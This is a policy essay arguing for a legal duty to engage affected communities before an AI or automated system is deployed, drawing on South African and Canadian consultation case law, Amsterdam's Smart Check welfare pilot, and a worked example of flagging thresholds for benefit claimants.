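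The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the constitution, brought the case that led to the final judgment on 5 May 2025. The applicants argued that the company had not registered with the regulator or assessed the risks, and that consent given in exchange for cryptocurrency is not valid (Kenya Law, 2025). Justice Roselyne Aburili barred the company from collecting biometric data in Kenya without an adequate assessment, or with consent obtained through such payments. She also cancelled the earlier collection and gave the company seven days to delete the data under the regulator's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons.

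The regulator has since confirmed that the company erased the scans, RegTech Africa reported. No other ruling here undid a deployment so completely. New scans had already been barred for 21 months by the time of the judgment. The company may start again, but only with an assessment and without the payments that had quickly attracted so many people. The Wild Coast order similarly requires a company that wants to explore to make a new application.

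In both cases the duty was to assess the risks in writing and, if they were high, to consult the regulator. The Act's section on assessments does not itself require an organisation to talk to the people whose data it collects. A company could therefore satisfy the judges with a good written assessment without hearing from people like those who queued for the Orb, who might have explained why they needed the money.

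### Data centres

Disputes over data centres differ because the people affected are the neighbours. A data centre uses the same land, water and electricity whether its computers assess benefit claims or make films, so courts apply planning and environmental law to it.

In February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly overturned Google's permit for a data centre in Cerrillos because the authorities had not properly considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. That September, Google said it would start over with a new application and use air cooling. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for a very large data centre complex beside the Manassas battlefield because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. The developers appealed.

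Indigenous communities can also rely on international law. In the Brazilian state of Ceará, the Anacé people have objected that nobody consulted them before the authorities licensed a data centre intended for TikTok. Brazil has ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may directly affect them.

These cases give neighbours some influence over a building, but they don't help a person, possibly in another country, who is wrongly refused a grant by software running in that building.

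### What made a judge stop a system

The French and Kenyan judges could act quickly because the breach was easy to see. They only had to check whether the committee had given its opinion or whether an impact assessment existed, not whether the software was any good. In the grant case, Twala had to examine how the checks worked and what burden they placed on people, and the government could keep its system running while it disputed his conclusions.

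Procedural breaches that are easy to identify are also easy to repair. Infopro Digital could use its tools again after a consultation, even though it ended in two negative opinions, and the Kenyan government resumed its identity scheme. In the cases where a design changed, the legal fault was in the substance of the decision. Google changed its cooling after a ruling about water, and the South Wales force learned which threshold to use after a ruling about bias. Twala's order would change the grant system more than any of these, if the appeal judges uphold it.

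How long a system stopped depended largely on when the judge intervened. The early interim order in Kenya protected people throughout the case, and CS Group paused because of a pending lawsuit. The grant applicants won at trial but had no interim order, and as of late November 2026 the checks had continued for 22 months after the judgment.

The only people these judges ordered a deployer to consult about an automated system were employees. No court ordered SASSA to consult grant applicants, or the police to consult the people they scanned.

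## Who is the affected community of an AI system, and who owes it the duty?

If a judge had ordered SASSA to engage with grant applicants, the agency would first have had to decide whom to invite. About 8 million people receive the grant, and many others gave up or never managed to apply online. By contrast, Johannesburg did not know exactly how many people lived in the San Jose building, but it knew the address and could knock on the doors.

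### Where the comparison with eviction breaks down

People facing eviction usually know it, but someone whose job application a program has ranked low, or whose benefit claim it has marked for investigation, may never learn that software was involved, so they cannot ask for a hearing. They also do not know the other people the program has scored, whereas occupiers' committees form among neighbours who share a building and a landlord.

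The harm can also be small for each person but large in total. Suppose a city's software handles 100,000 claims a year and takes each claimant ten extra minutes. Together they lose more than 16,000 hours, but nobody would go to a meeting about a ten-minute delay, and a regulator or a good test would handle the problem better than engagement. If the software instead wrongly stops payments to 1% of claimants, 1,000 households lose their income, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Engagement is much more useful here, because people the old system wrongly investigated can explain what happens to a family in that position.

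A sensible rule would require a new round of engagement when a change matters to the people scored, such as a new source of data, a lower threshold for investigation, or an automatic refusal where a caseworker used to decide. An eviction happens once, but suppliers update software all the time, so a duty to engage over every update would be unworkable. A duty that applied only to the first version would soon have little effect, as the France Télévisions chatbot case showed.

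Responsibility for an AI system is also harder to trace, because a city may buy a program from a supplier that built it on another company's model. In Olivia Road, Yacoob could insist that two departments belonged to a single city, but a judge can't treat the city, its supplier and the model's developer as one organization.

The most serious gap is that an organisation can deploy an AI system without a judge's permission, whereas a city must go to court before it evicts anyone. The people the system harms have to discover it, find a lawyer and sue, usually after the damage is done. By then the organisation already has what it wants and, like Tshwane at Schubart Park, has little reason to negotiate.

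### A welfare eligibility system

These problems are smallest in welfare. An agency has the names and addresses of everyone it pays and often deals with them for years. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) notes that research on child welfare algorithms often involves social workers, affected parents and government officials. An agency could easily draw up a similar list.

Amsterdam did something close to this with Smart Check, a program it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for its investigators to examine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that represents the city's roughly 35,000 recipients. After the council commented, the city reduced the number of variables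 in the program, dropping some that could cause bias, such as age.

The Council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. In its first tests that May, the program wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as those with Western ones. Engineers corrected this by reweighting the training data, but some bias, including against women, appeared when the city tried the program on real applications, and it abandoned the project, according to the Pulitzer Center. The project ended in September 2023, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, cited in *Researchworthiness*.

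Engagement was therefore feasible, and it improved the design. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But the Council's main objection, that the program was out of proportion to the problem, needed no technical knowledge, and the city could have weighed it before spending more on development. The city found the bias, by contrast, through testing. The same tests showed that human caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so abandoning the program did not make the process fair.

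Officials can't reliably guess what recipients think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when researchers rewarded them for realistic answers. A survey of the general public would not solve this, since a random sample of 1,000 Amsterdam residents would include only about 40 welfare recipients. Even the Council was an imperfect match for the people affected, because Smart Check scored new applicants, some of whom had never received welfare.

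### A hiring tool

An employer knows who has applied for its jobs but not who will. Applicants compete with each other, most of them leave after one rejection, and no organisation represents them all. Some people never appear in the records because the hiring tool put them off, for example a person with a speech impairment who gives up at an automated video interview. Works councils in France and Germany can't represent applicants in this way, since current employees elect them.

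Disability organisations, trade unions and groups that fight age or race discrimination could speak for many of those at risk, but each knows about a kind of discrimination that people already recognise. If a tool marks down anyone who took three years off to care for a parent, there may be no organisation to speak for them. The employer or supplier therefore has to test the tool to find out whom it disadvantages, then look for those people.

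A large employer could pay a panel of recent applicants, including rejected ones, to try its hiring tool and discuss the results. A firm with ten staff could not afford to, and it probably uses the same product as thousands of other firms. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software, after more than a hundred rejections from employers that he said used it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Each employer had seen only its own rejections, so Workday was best placed to find any pattern.

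### A chatbot used by millions

The company behind a general-purpose chatbot can contact its account holders, but many of the people the chatbot affects have no account, and nobody could plausibly speak for all of them. They include pupils whose teacher marks essays with it, patients whose doctor uses it to summarise their notes, and anyone it falsely accuses.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to involve the public in foundation models, the large general models that run chatbots and that other organisations adapt to many tasks. In the most common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model on their choices. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model. It kept principles with broad agreement and left out more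 controversial ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. Other developers invited outside experts to look for weaknesses.

In nearly all these exercises, the developer decided what to do with the answers. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. Companies have little incentive to share control, and people's knowledge comes from particular settings, while a general model isn't built for any one setting. A teacher, for example, can say much more about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom than about whether a model should value respectfulness above clarity.

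Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation closer to where a model is used. In health care, patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, identify risks and audit a shared transcription model. Each clinic would then decide with its patients and staff whether to use the tool. The examples are hypothetical, and a model that a hospital adapts still inherits faults from the model it is built on. They also suggest that journalists could put pressure on developers by pooling their copyright claims, but patients usually have nothing comparable to withhold.

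Engagement over a general chatbot as a whole isn't feasible, but engagement over a specific feature can be. For example, a company could discuss with young people, parents and crisis counsellors how its chatbot should respond to talk of suicide. A school or clinic that adopts the chatbot can engage its own pupils or patients.

### When the duty begins and how much it requires

Canadian law has a developed answer to both questions. The Haida people have claimed the islands of Haida Gwaii, off British Columbia, for more than a century. In 1961 the province licensed a forestry company to cut timber on part of the land. It later replaced the licence several times and approved its transfer to another company, Weyerhaeuser, without the Haida's consent. The province argued that it had no duty to consult the Haida until they had proved their rights. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this argument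 in *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004), because the forest may be gone by the time a claim is proved.

In Haida Nation v British Columbia (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the duty begins when the government knows, or ought to know, that an Indigenous right may exist and is considering something that might harm it (paragraph 35). How much consultation the government owes depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm (paragraph 39). If the claim is weak or the harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any issues people raise. If the claim is strong and money could not make up for the harm, it may have to let people make submissions, give them a formal part in the decision, and explain in writing how their concerns affected the decision (paragraphs 43 and 44).

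Even the deepest consultation before a claim is proved does not give the claimants a veto (paragraph 48), but it must come early enough to affect the decision. The province had consulted the Haida about individual cutting permits, but the licence and its plans largely determined how much timber the company could take, so the Supreme Court of Canada required consultation on the licence itself (paragraph 76). The equivalent for a welfare agency is to engage affected people before it chooses an AI system, when it can still decide against one.

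A duty based on what the organisation knows suits AI well, because it doesn't depend on the people affected finding out and complaining. Developers often know that their systems affect people who don't use them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 people who work on AI. Of these, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. The respondents came mostly from an online research panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the industry, but the gap is wide.

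The Canadian scale's measure of seriousness transfers easily to AI, but its measure of the strength of a claim to land does not, because welfare claimants are not asserting title. One substitute is the strength of the entitlement at risk. Someone whose existing benefit a program could stop has a stronger claim than a job applicant, who is entitled to fair treatment but not to the job. On that basis, a welfare agency would owe claimants a formal role in the decision and written reasons. An employer would owe at least discussion with the groups most likely to lose out, and more if the tool rejects people without human review. A chatbot company would usually owe notice and a way to raise problems, with fuller engagement over features that put a specific group at serious risk.

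A system's consequences for people should determine whether the duty applies. A duty limited to "AI" could miss a system as simple as SASSA's bank check. A duty that required a minimum number of affected people would miss small groups that face grave harm, such as the Indigenous prisoners in *Ewert*.

One weakness of a sliding scale is that the organisation makes the first estimate and gains from a low one. The Canadian judges partly addressed this by indicating that a court would probably check for itself whether the government had misjudged the seriousness of the impact, but would judge the consultation process only for reasonableness (paragraphs 62 and 63). AI engagement would need the same two standards of review, since an agency could otherwise reduce its own duty by calling its system low-risk.

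### A duty over an automated system

In 2023 a British Columbia court applied these rules to a website that automatically accepted mineral claims from anyone eligible. The site handled 5,000 to 6,000 new claims a year, and the province consulted First Nations only when a claim holder later needed permits. As Wright (2023) explains in *British Columbia Free Entry Mining System Triggers Duty to Consult*, the province argued that registration did too little harm to require consultation. Justice Alan Ross disagreed, partly because a claim let its holder dig pits and remove up to 1,000 tonnes of ore a year as samples.

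Ross found the breach in the Chief Gold Commissioner's decision to set up automatic registration without any system for consultation. By the same reasoning, an authority that can't hold a meeting about every automated decision can still engage people on the rules, such as which cases the software should leave to a human. Engagement with individuals, which Olivia Road also required, can follow when the software flags someone's case.

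As a remedy, Ross gave the province 18 months to design a consultation programme, without saying what it should contain, and refused to cancel existing claims. In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal went further, according to Mondaq's *UNDRIP Becomes Enforceable Law in BC*, and held that the online system was inconsistent with article 32(2) of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under that article, states consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their land.

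Canada's duty to consult rests on the "honour of the Crown", the state's obligation to deal honourably with the Indigenous peoples who were there before it claimed sovereignty. A benefit claimant or job applicant affected by an AI system would need a different basis, such as a constitutional right or a statute.

### Can a private organisation owe the duty?

Under section 8(2) of South Africa's Constitution, a right binds private parties to the extent that the nature of the right and of the duty it imposes allows. The Constitutional Court considered this rule in *Governing Body of the Juma Musjid Primary School & Others v Essay* (2011), where a private trust owned the land under a public school in Durban.

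The provincial education department had never signed the tenancy agreement that the law required, and it repeatedly broke promises to pay the trust. The trust applied to evict the school, and the High Court granted the eviction, holding that only the state owed the pupils anything. Justice Bess Nkabinde, writing for the Constitutional Court, disagreed. Only the state had to provide schooling, but the trust had a duty not to impair the schooling the pupils already had. Because the trust had allowed the school onto its land, it had to minimise the harm of removing it.

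The trust had met that duty by negotiating with the department for years before suing. Even so, the Court set aside the eviction because the High Court had not asked where the pupils would go. In September 2010 the Court ordered the province and the trust to try to reach an agreement. They failed, and in December, once the province had arranged places at other schools, the Court let the eviction proceed.

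So a private body can owe a constitutional duty, and a court can order it to engage. But Nkabinde stressed that section 8(2) does not transfer the state's duties to private parties, and the trust's obligation arose only because it had agreed to host a public school. The negotiations that counted in the trust's favour were mainly with the department, not with parents.

A company that runs welfare software for an agency looks most like the trust, since people depend on it for a public service. In 2014 the same Court held that Cash Paymaster Services, the company then paying out social grants, had constitutional obligations to beneficiaries and could not simply abandon them. A duty to engage is harder to establish for an employer. South Africa's Constitution forbids private parties to discriminate unfairly, so a biased hiring tool could breach an applicant's rights, but a right against discrimination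 does not plainly include a right to be consulted. The case for a duty is weakest for a chatbot company whose product has no public role. Courts would probably need a statute to impose the duty on employers or chatbot companies.

### Deployer, developer or licensing authority

Canada places the duty on the state alone. A lower court had held that Weyerhaeuser also owed it, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling. The government may delegate procedural tasks to a company, such as holding meetings, but remains legally responsible for the consultation (paragraph 53). The judges also rejected the argument that the company should owe the duty because this would give the Haida a better remedy. The province could already change the licence terms or legislate (paragraph 55).

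There is a good case for placing the duty on the licensing authority for AI as well, because it can refuse permission and has less to gain from a favourable answer than the company does. South African mining law leaves consultation to the applicant, with poor results on the Wild Coast. But most AI deployments need no licence, so there is often no such authority. Where the state deploys the system, as in Amsterdam, it has the same conflict of interest as a company.

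The deployer decides whether to use the system, what it is for, whom it scores, and what happens to someone with a bad score. But a buyer can't always change the product. Amsterdam could drop variables from Smart Check because its own staff had built it, whereas South Wales Police could not see their supplier's training data.

A developer's choices affect every customer, and it often makes them before any customer is involved. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and none described a project whose team had set its objectives with users or other affected people. Most said outsiders came in late, when there was something to show them. If only deployers owe the duty, it may come too late to change the most important design choices. But a developer doesn't know how a particular city treats people its software flags, and it cannot promise them that the city will listen.

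The deployer should therefore owe the main duty to the people affected, because it has the relationship with them and can still decide not to use the system. As in Canada, it could hire others to run the process but would remain responsible for it. The developer should have to give deployers the information they need for honest engagement, and should itself engage representative groups on features that all its customers share. Small employers could then rely on that work and add only what is specific to their own jobs. The state would define which uses trigger the duty and check the most serious ones before they start. Each of these parties could blame the others, which is a reason to name one of them as answerable to the public.

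### The "Right to AI"

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, argue for a broader right, not tied to a particular deployment, for everyone affected by AI to help shape and govern it. They draw on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape the places where they live. They describe four levels of influence. At the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. At the second, companies take some account of users' views, and at the third, governments set rules. At the highest, citizens control AI directly through bodies such as assemblies and trusts that own data.

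Mushkani and colleagues examined nine projects. One was WeBuildAI, in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to allocate donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it sent more donations than human staff had to poorer areas with less access to food. Yet Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that many participatory projects share knowledge more than power.

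They also discuss the main objections, which are that citizens' bodies may lack expertise, reach different rules in different places, or favour local prejudices. They reply that such bodies would complement national regulation, and that specialists would still guide technical questions in fields such as medicine and aviation. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves a harder problem. AI affects nearly everyone, so a right held by everyone affected may do little for those with most to lose. A citizens' assembly on welfare software could outvote welfare claimants as easily as a city council could. The proposal also doesn't settle whom an affected person would sue, or for what.

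*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a narrower version that looks more like a legal duty. It covers systems that cities use to score streets or generate images for planning. The city would have to document these systems, and standing groups of residents would record which standards people agree on and which they dispute. These groups could recommend pausing or revising a system. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), adds triggers for reapproving a system after it changes, which would address the problem of updates.

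His work in Montréal also shows that engagement can fail to produce an answer. Residents compared images from a model adjusted to local preferences with images from the original. They preferred the adjusted model in a third of the 2,100 comparisons and had no preference in 52%. Mushkani argues that cities should record such indecision instead of forcing a result. But his street-scoring system is expressly not for decisions about individuals, so the Montréal studies can't show how a residents' group would deal with software that stops someone's income.

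Nobody has settled who would pay for participation. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites an argument that large-scale participation would need investment comparable to what allowed commercial AI to grow. Companies are unlikely to spend that much voluntarily, and a city that funds a residents' group can withdraw the money when the group objects.

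## What would make an AI engagement duty more than a procedure?

A city can pay for a residents' group, listen to it and change nothing. At Joe Slovo, officials often used meetings to pass on decisions they had already made. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned that AI projects could do the same. They called this "participation-washing" and compared it with aid projects in which powerful agencies manufactured local people's consent.

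Sloane and colleagues also explain why consultation tends to fade. A company may pay for workshops while it develops a product, but then expect to sell the product in new places without paying for more. A hospital may therefore get a system that reflects the views of patients in another country. Sloane and colleagues recommend designing each consultation for its own setting and paying people for work that improves a system, much of which users now do for free.

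Later reviews suggest the warning was justified. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles in which most projects gave outsiders no influence over the core objectives. *Participatory AI* similarly reports that most participation came after developers had settled the basic design. Mushkani's findings in *Voices in the Loop* (2026) are more encouraging. He mapped 131 projects and found that people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in building or training it. But he included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so his findings describe the better cases.

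In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why consultation so rarely changes anything. They read 22 documents about public systems in three American places, including Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores families when someone reports possible child maltreatment. The county wrote that it had sought the community's input, including at six meetings about the project, but the stakeholders it listed were its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows affected families taking part. Families had told researchers that the program treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the official documents don't record this objection.

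Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies decide in advance which kinds of comment their records can include, so that a worry about data security gets recorded but a demand not to use the program doesn't. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". Their evidence is what officials wrote down, so an official may have considered an objection without recording it. But without a record, neither the public nor a judge can check whether the official did.

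### Where participation changed a system

Amsterdam's welfare program, Smart Check, is the best-documented case, and the Participation Council got some variables removed from it. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, calls citizen participation crucial because the concerns that ended the project matched the Council's.

The order of events suggests the Council played a smaller role. The city ran its pilot about a year after the Council had asked it to stop. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, after the pilot's results left the city unable to rule out discrimination. The Council's objections may have made it easier for him to end the project, but he seems to have done so mainly because of the pilot's results.

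Tenant groups in New York helped shape a model for sorting complaints to the city's buildings department, according to *Scaling the Queue* (2026). They were frustrated that the city acknowledged complaints without any visible follow-up, and they distrusted opaque algorithms. Partly because of what they said, the designers explicitly made it a goal of the model to keep homes in use, and recommended giving complainants explanations they could understand. The groups influenced the model's goals, but that does not show that tenants would get repairs sooner.

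In both cities people influenced the design but did not decide whether officials would use the system. Pandey and Saxena found no public AI system in which good workshops, without outside legal authority, had made officials answerable to the people affected. Even a legal duty has to be specific. In *Mamba*, the court ordered Gauteng to engage, and officials treated that as keeping people informed.

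### A city with 40,000 claimants

Suppose a city pays benefits to 40,000 people, of whom 800 are not eligible. It wants to buy a program that flags claims for investigation and has two settings. Setting A flags 10% of eligible claimants and 75% of ineligible ones. Setting B flags 2% of eligible claimants and 50% of ineligible ones.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants flagged, out of 39,200 | 3,920 | 784 |
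| Ineligible claimants flagged, out of 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Total flagged | 4,520 | 1,184 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 87% | 66% |
| Share of all 40,000 claimants classified correctly | 90% | 97% |

Setting A catches 200 more ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 3,136 more eligible ones, or about 16 for each extra person caught. Neither setting is obviously right. If a flag only means that a caseworker rereads the file, Setting A may be acceptable. If the city stops paying people as soon as the program flags them, Setting A cuts off 3,920 eligible households.

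When the city stops payment may matter more than which threshold it uses. Suppose each check takes three weeks. If the city uses Setting A and stops payment before checking, it withholds 11,760 weekly payments from eligible households and avoids 1,800 payments to ineligible ones. Under Setting B the figures are 2,352 and 1,200, so the city still withholds about twice as many payments from eligible households as from ineligible ones. If it keeps paying until a caseworker has checked, eligible households lose no income under either setting unless the caseworker also makes a mistake.

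Claimants might also know why the program makes mistakes. Suppose 4,000 of the eligible claimants have irregular wages, and Setting A flags 1,600 of them. That is 40%, compared with less than 7% of the other eligible claimants, a difference the 10% average doesn't show. Someone paid weekly could point out that her income seems to jump in any month with five paydays. The engineers could fix that once they knew about it.

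### Engaging before the city commits itself

The city should engage with claimants while it can still decide not to use the program. Kollapen's Wild Coast ruling depended partly on whether later consultation could still lead to a refusal. The city should therefore talk to claimants before it signs a contract that would be expensive to leave.

Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, as Pandey and Saxena recount. By the time residents opposed the renewal at a council meeting in September 2020, the police had been using the technology for about three years, and the council extended the contract. A city that needs a pilot to learn how a program performs could still run one, if the pilot is short and the contract lets the city cancel without a penalty.

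In his work on public space, Mushkani proposes giving residents authority at fixed points in a project, where cities usually ask only for feedback. This brings back the worry about vetoes raised in *Joe Slovo*, but engagement that begins early doesn't have to end in agreement. In Oakland, the most successful of Pandey and Saxena's three cases, the elected council still makes the final decision. It may approve a surveillance technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

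This requires the city to show why the program is worth using, and that is the feature most worth copying. Claimants would not have to prove that the program is harmful, which they could hardly do before anyone has used it.

### What claimants need to know

The city could truthfully tell claimants that Setting A is 90% accurate. That figure is nearly useless to them, because a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. They need to know what the program is for, how many eligible people it would flag and from which groups, and what happens to people after they are flagged. They also need to see the alternatives, including the other setting and the city's current method.

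South African judges have recognised that people can't make proposals without knowing the available options, which is why Johannesburg had to give the Ryckloff occupiers a list of its properties. A table of the program's possible settings would serve the same purpose for claimants.

Some claimants want more than error rates. Ceylan, a Dutch woman quoted in Kersing's doctoral thesis (2026), says people on benefits should be able to see every file, notification and note the municipality holds on them. She has a good point, because error rates help claimants as a group to argue about the program, but an individual needs her own file to show that a flag was wrong.

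Affected communities can sometimes spot bias in an AI system from a list of its variables. Rotterdam stopped using its welfare fraud program in 2023 after journalists exposed its bias, particularly against migrant mothers in poor districts. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found this bias before using the program by examining its categories and their history. If they are right, mothers' groups could have warned the city without seeing any code.

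Amsterdam did better. At the end of 2021, its staff explained Smart Check's purpose, data, parameters and bias analysis to the Participation Council. But accounts of the pilot that followed conflict. The city's research site reports that false positives fell, whereas the Pulitzer Center reports that the program flagged more applicants than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Publishing the counts for both methods, as in the table above, would let anyone see which account is right.

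### Advisers and reasons

Claimants can't make much use of error rates by group without someone who can explain and question those figures. The Wild Coast communities did not know they could challenge the government until they met lawyers. Even Oakland's commission struggled because it had nine volunteers and no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it had requested.

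The city should therefore pay for an adviser whom the claimants choose, as French employers largely do for their staff committees. The adviser need not cost much compared with what cities already spend on their own advice. Amsterdam paid the consultancy Deloitte €35,000, and Deloitte approved the project.

Claimants should also be paid for their time, as Mushkani's participants in Montréal were. The payments must not count as income, or someone could lose their benefit for attending a meeting. SASSA's bank check counted any deposit as income, so it would have counted these payments too.

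After the talks, the city should publish what people proposed and its reason for each rejection. Yacoob required municipalities to give the judge a complete and accurate account of engagement. But a full record can still hide the fact that a decision was never open to change, as the Wild Coast consultants' compilation of comments did.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to a change in the system or its rules. It also requires people to state whether they are speaking for themselves or for others. Such a ledger would have shown immediately that Allegheny County's stakeholders included no affected families.

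The city might record that claimants asked it to keep paying people until a caseworker had checked, and that it refused because of the cost. Claimants could then point out that stopping payment first withholds far more from eligible people than it saves. The record should also include the proposal not to use the program at all. In its account, Amsterdam mentions removing potentially discriminatory variables but gives no reason for continuing despite the Council's argument that the program was out of proportion to the problem.

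Reasons also matter to people who lose the argument. Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to testify without answering them is a harm separate from the harm the system does. Kollapen made a related point when he treated consultation as a matter of dignity. An answer shows people that an official had to think about what they asked for, even if they don't get it.

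### A minimum that talks cannot bargain away

A claimant whose rent is due next week may accept a bad compromise. Liebenberg saw this risk in negotiations over housing. Some protections should therefore apply whatever the talks produce. In *Blue Moonlight*, the occupiers of Saratoga Avenue did not have to win temporary housing by negotiating. The Constitutional Court held that Johannesburg was both entitled and obliged to provide temporary accommodation to desperately poor people who would otherwise become homeless, and ordered the city to house 86 of them, according to Politicsweb's *Constitutional Court declares City of Johannesburg's Housing Policy Unconstitutional*.

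For benefit claimants, the equivalent would be a rule that no payment stops because of a flag alone. A caseworker would first have to look at the case, tell the claimant what seems wrong and give them a chance to reply. Claimants would also need a way to reply without the internet, as Twala ordered for South Africa's grant applicants.

A promise of human review is weak if reviewers have too little time. Setting A produces 4,520 flags. If the city gives one caseworker a month to review them, she has about two minutes for each and will probably accept what the program suggests. At an hour each, the reviews would keep about three people busy for a year. The minimum should require enough staff time for a real check, and a city that can't provide that time would have to flag fewer people.

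The right minimum is less obvious in other settings. A job applicant has no payment to protect, so the minimum might require an employer to test its tool for discrimination before using it and to have a person reconsider a rejection on request.

### After the launch

The city could later move from Setting B to Setting A without changing the software, and the program would wrongly flag 3,136 more people. A change like that should trigger new engagement because it matters to the people the program scores.

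New results can be as good a reason to reopen discussion as new settings. Smart Check treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally in its final tests, but in the live pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often. Claimants who had agreed to the program because of the tests would have had good reason to ask for another discussion.

The parties could agree in advance on when the city must stop using a model. *Scaling the Queue* recommends suspending its model if differences between demographic groups grow beyond a set margin, or if it detects fewer building defects over 60 days than the city's existing method. With limits like these, the parties would not need a new round of meetings after each minor update. Mushkani would write such conditions into the purchase contract, with clauses on updates and when the contract ends.

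Someone also has to keep checking. In Olivia Road, nobody had to report to a judge on permanent housing after the judgment, and the temporary rooms became permanent. A yearly public report, like the one Oakland requires for surveillance technology, would at least show whether the city was still keeping its promises.

### When a judge can step in

A court must be able to pause a system before it does harm that money can't repair, such as a family losing its home while waiting for a city to repay a missed benefit. The Wild Coast communities applied for an urgent order on 2 December 2021 and got one on 28 December, according to the Supreme Court of Appeal (2024). The South African grant applicants had no such order, and the faulty checks continued after they won.

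The harder problem is that a city needs a judge's permission to evict someone but not to launch a program. A statute could narrow this gap by letting a city rely on a program's flag only if it has a record of engagement. A claimant whose payment stopped could then ask for that record in an ordinary benefits appeal, and the city would have to explain how it engaged, as it must when it asks a judge for an eviction order. Because this would protect only people who appeal, organisations would also need the right to challenge the program as a whole.

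Suppose the city consults only as a formality. In January it signs a three-year contract, with Setting A as the supplier's default. In April it publishes a 60-page assessment online and holds an evening meeting, which six charities and two claimants attend. An official says that the program is 90% accurate and that a person makes every final decision. One of the claimants asks why the city needs the program at all, and the minutes record this as "concerns about communication". The city rewrites the letter it will send to flagged claimants, announces that it has consulted the community, and launches the program in May as planned.

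A judge who asked only whether a meeting took place would find nothing wrong. The High Court in Joe Slovo made this mistake when it treated the number of meetings as a sign of good engagement. Under the duty described here, the judge would ask whether the city could still have said no in April, and whether it told claimants that 87% of the flags would be wrong. She would also ask for the city's answer to each proposal, including the one to abandon the program, and check whether payments stopped before a caseworker had properly reviewed the case.

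None of this requires the judge to choose between the settings. If the city defended Setting A as the more accurate one, she could reject that reason, because Setting A is less accurate by the city's own figures. If the city had hired enough caseworkers and kept paying people until the caseworkers had checked their cases, she would probably have to accept Setting A even if she preferred B. If the city's reasons were inadequate, she could set the decision aside and send it back with an instruction to consider the claimants' proposals. The city could then choose Setting A again, with better reasons.

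### Delay, cost and who gets to speak

Engagement takes time, and delay can be expensive. If each ineligible claimant in the example receives €1,000 a month, a three-month delay costs the city up to €1.2 million that Setting B would have saved. The true figure would be lower because the city's existing checks already catch some of these claimants, but it could still far exceed the cost of the talks.

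Much of the delay is avoidable if engagement runs alongside the testing a careful city has to do anyway. Engagement can also prevent waste. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, not including Deloitte's fee, and the Council had made its main objection more than a year before the pilot. But the city had expected the program to save €2.4 million a year, so it would have paid for itself quickly if it had worked.

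An engagement duty needs an exception for emergencies, such as criminals claiming thousands of benefits with stolen identities. The exception in Detroit's 2021 surveillance ordinance is a poor model. The ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote, but the police can avoid the usual process in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves. An exception for AI should expire after a fixed period, and a judge should be able to decide whether there was an emergency.

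Organised groups may also take over the process. Members of a claimants' union may have received benefits for years and care less about new applicants, and a charity that runs services for the city may not want to offend it. Yacoob's requirement to engage people both individually and collectively helps with this. The city could invite a random sample of claimants as well as the organisations, and publish who funds each organisation. No group would have a veto, so a group would gain less by controlling the process than it would where the law requires consent.

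The authority can also control the process, which is probably the greater danger. Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. In its account, the city doesn't connect this with Smart Check, but a group that exists at the city's discretion has a reason to be careful about what it opposes. A law should therefore guarantee the group's existence and budget.

### Trade secrets, security and judges

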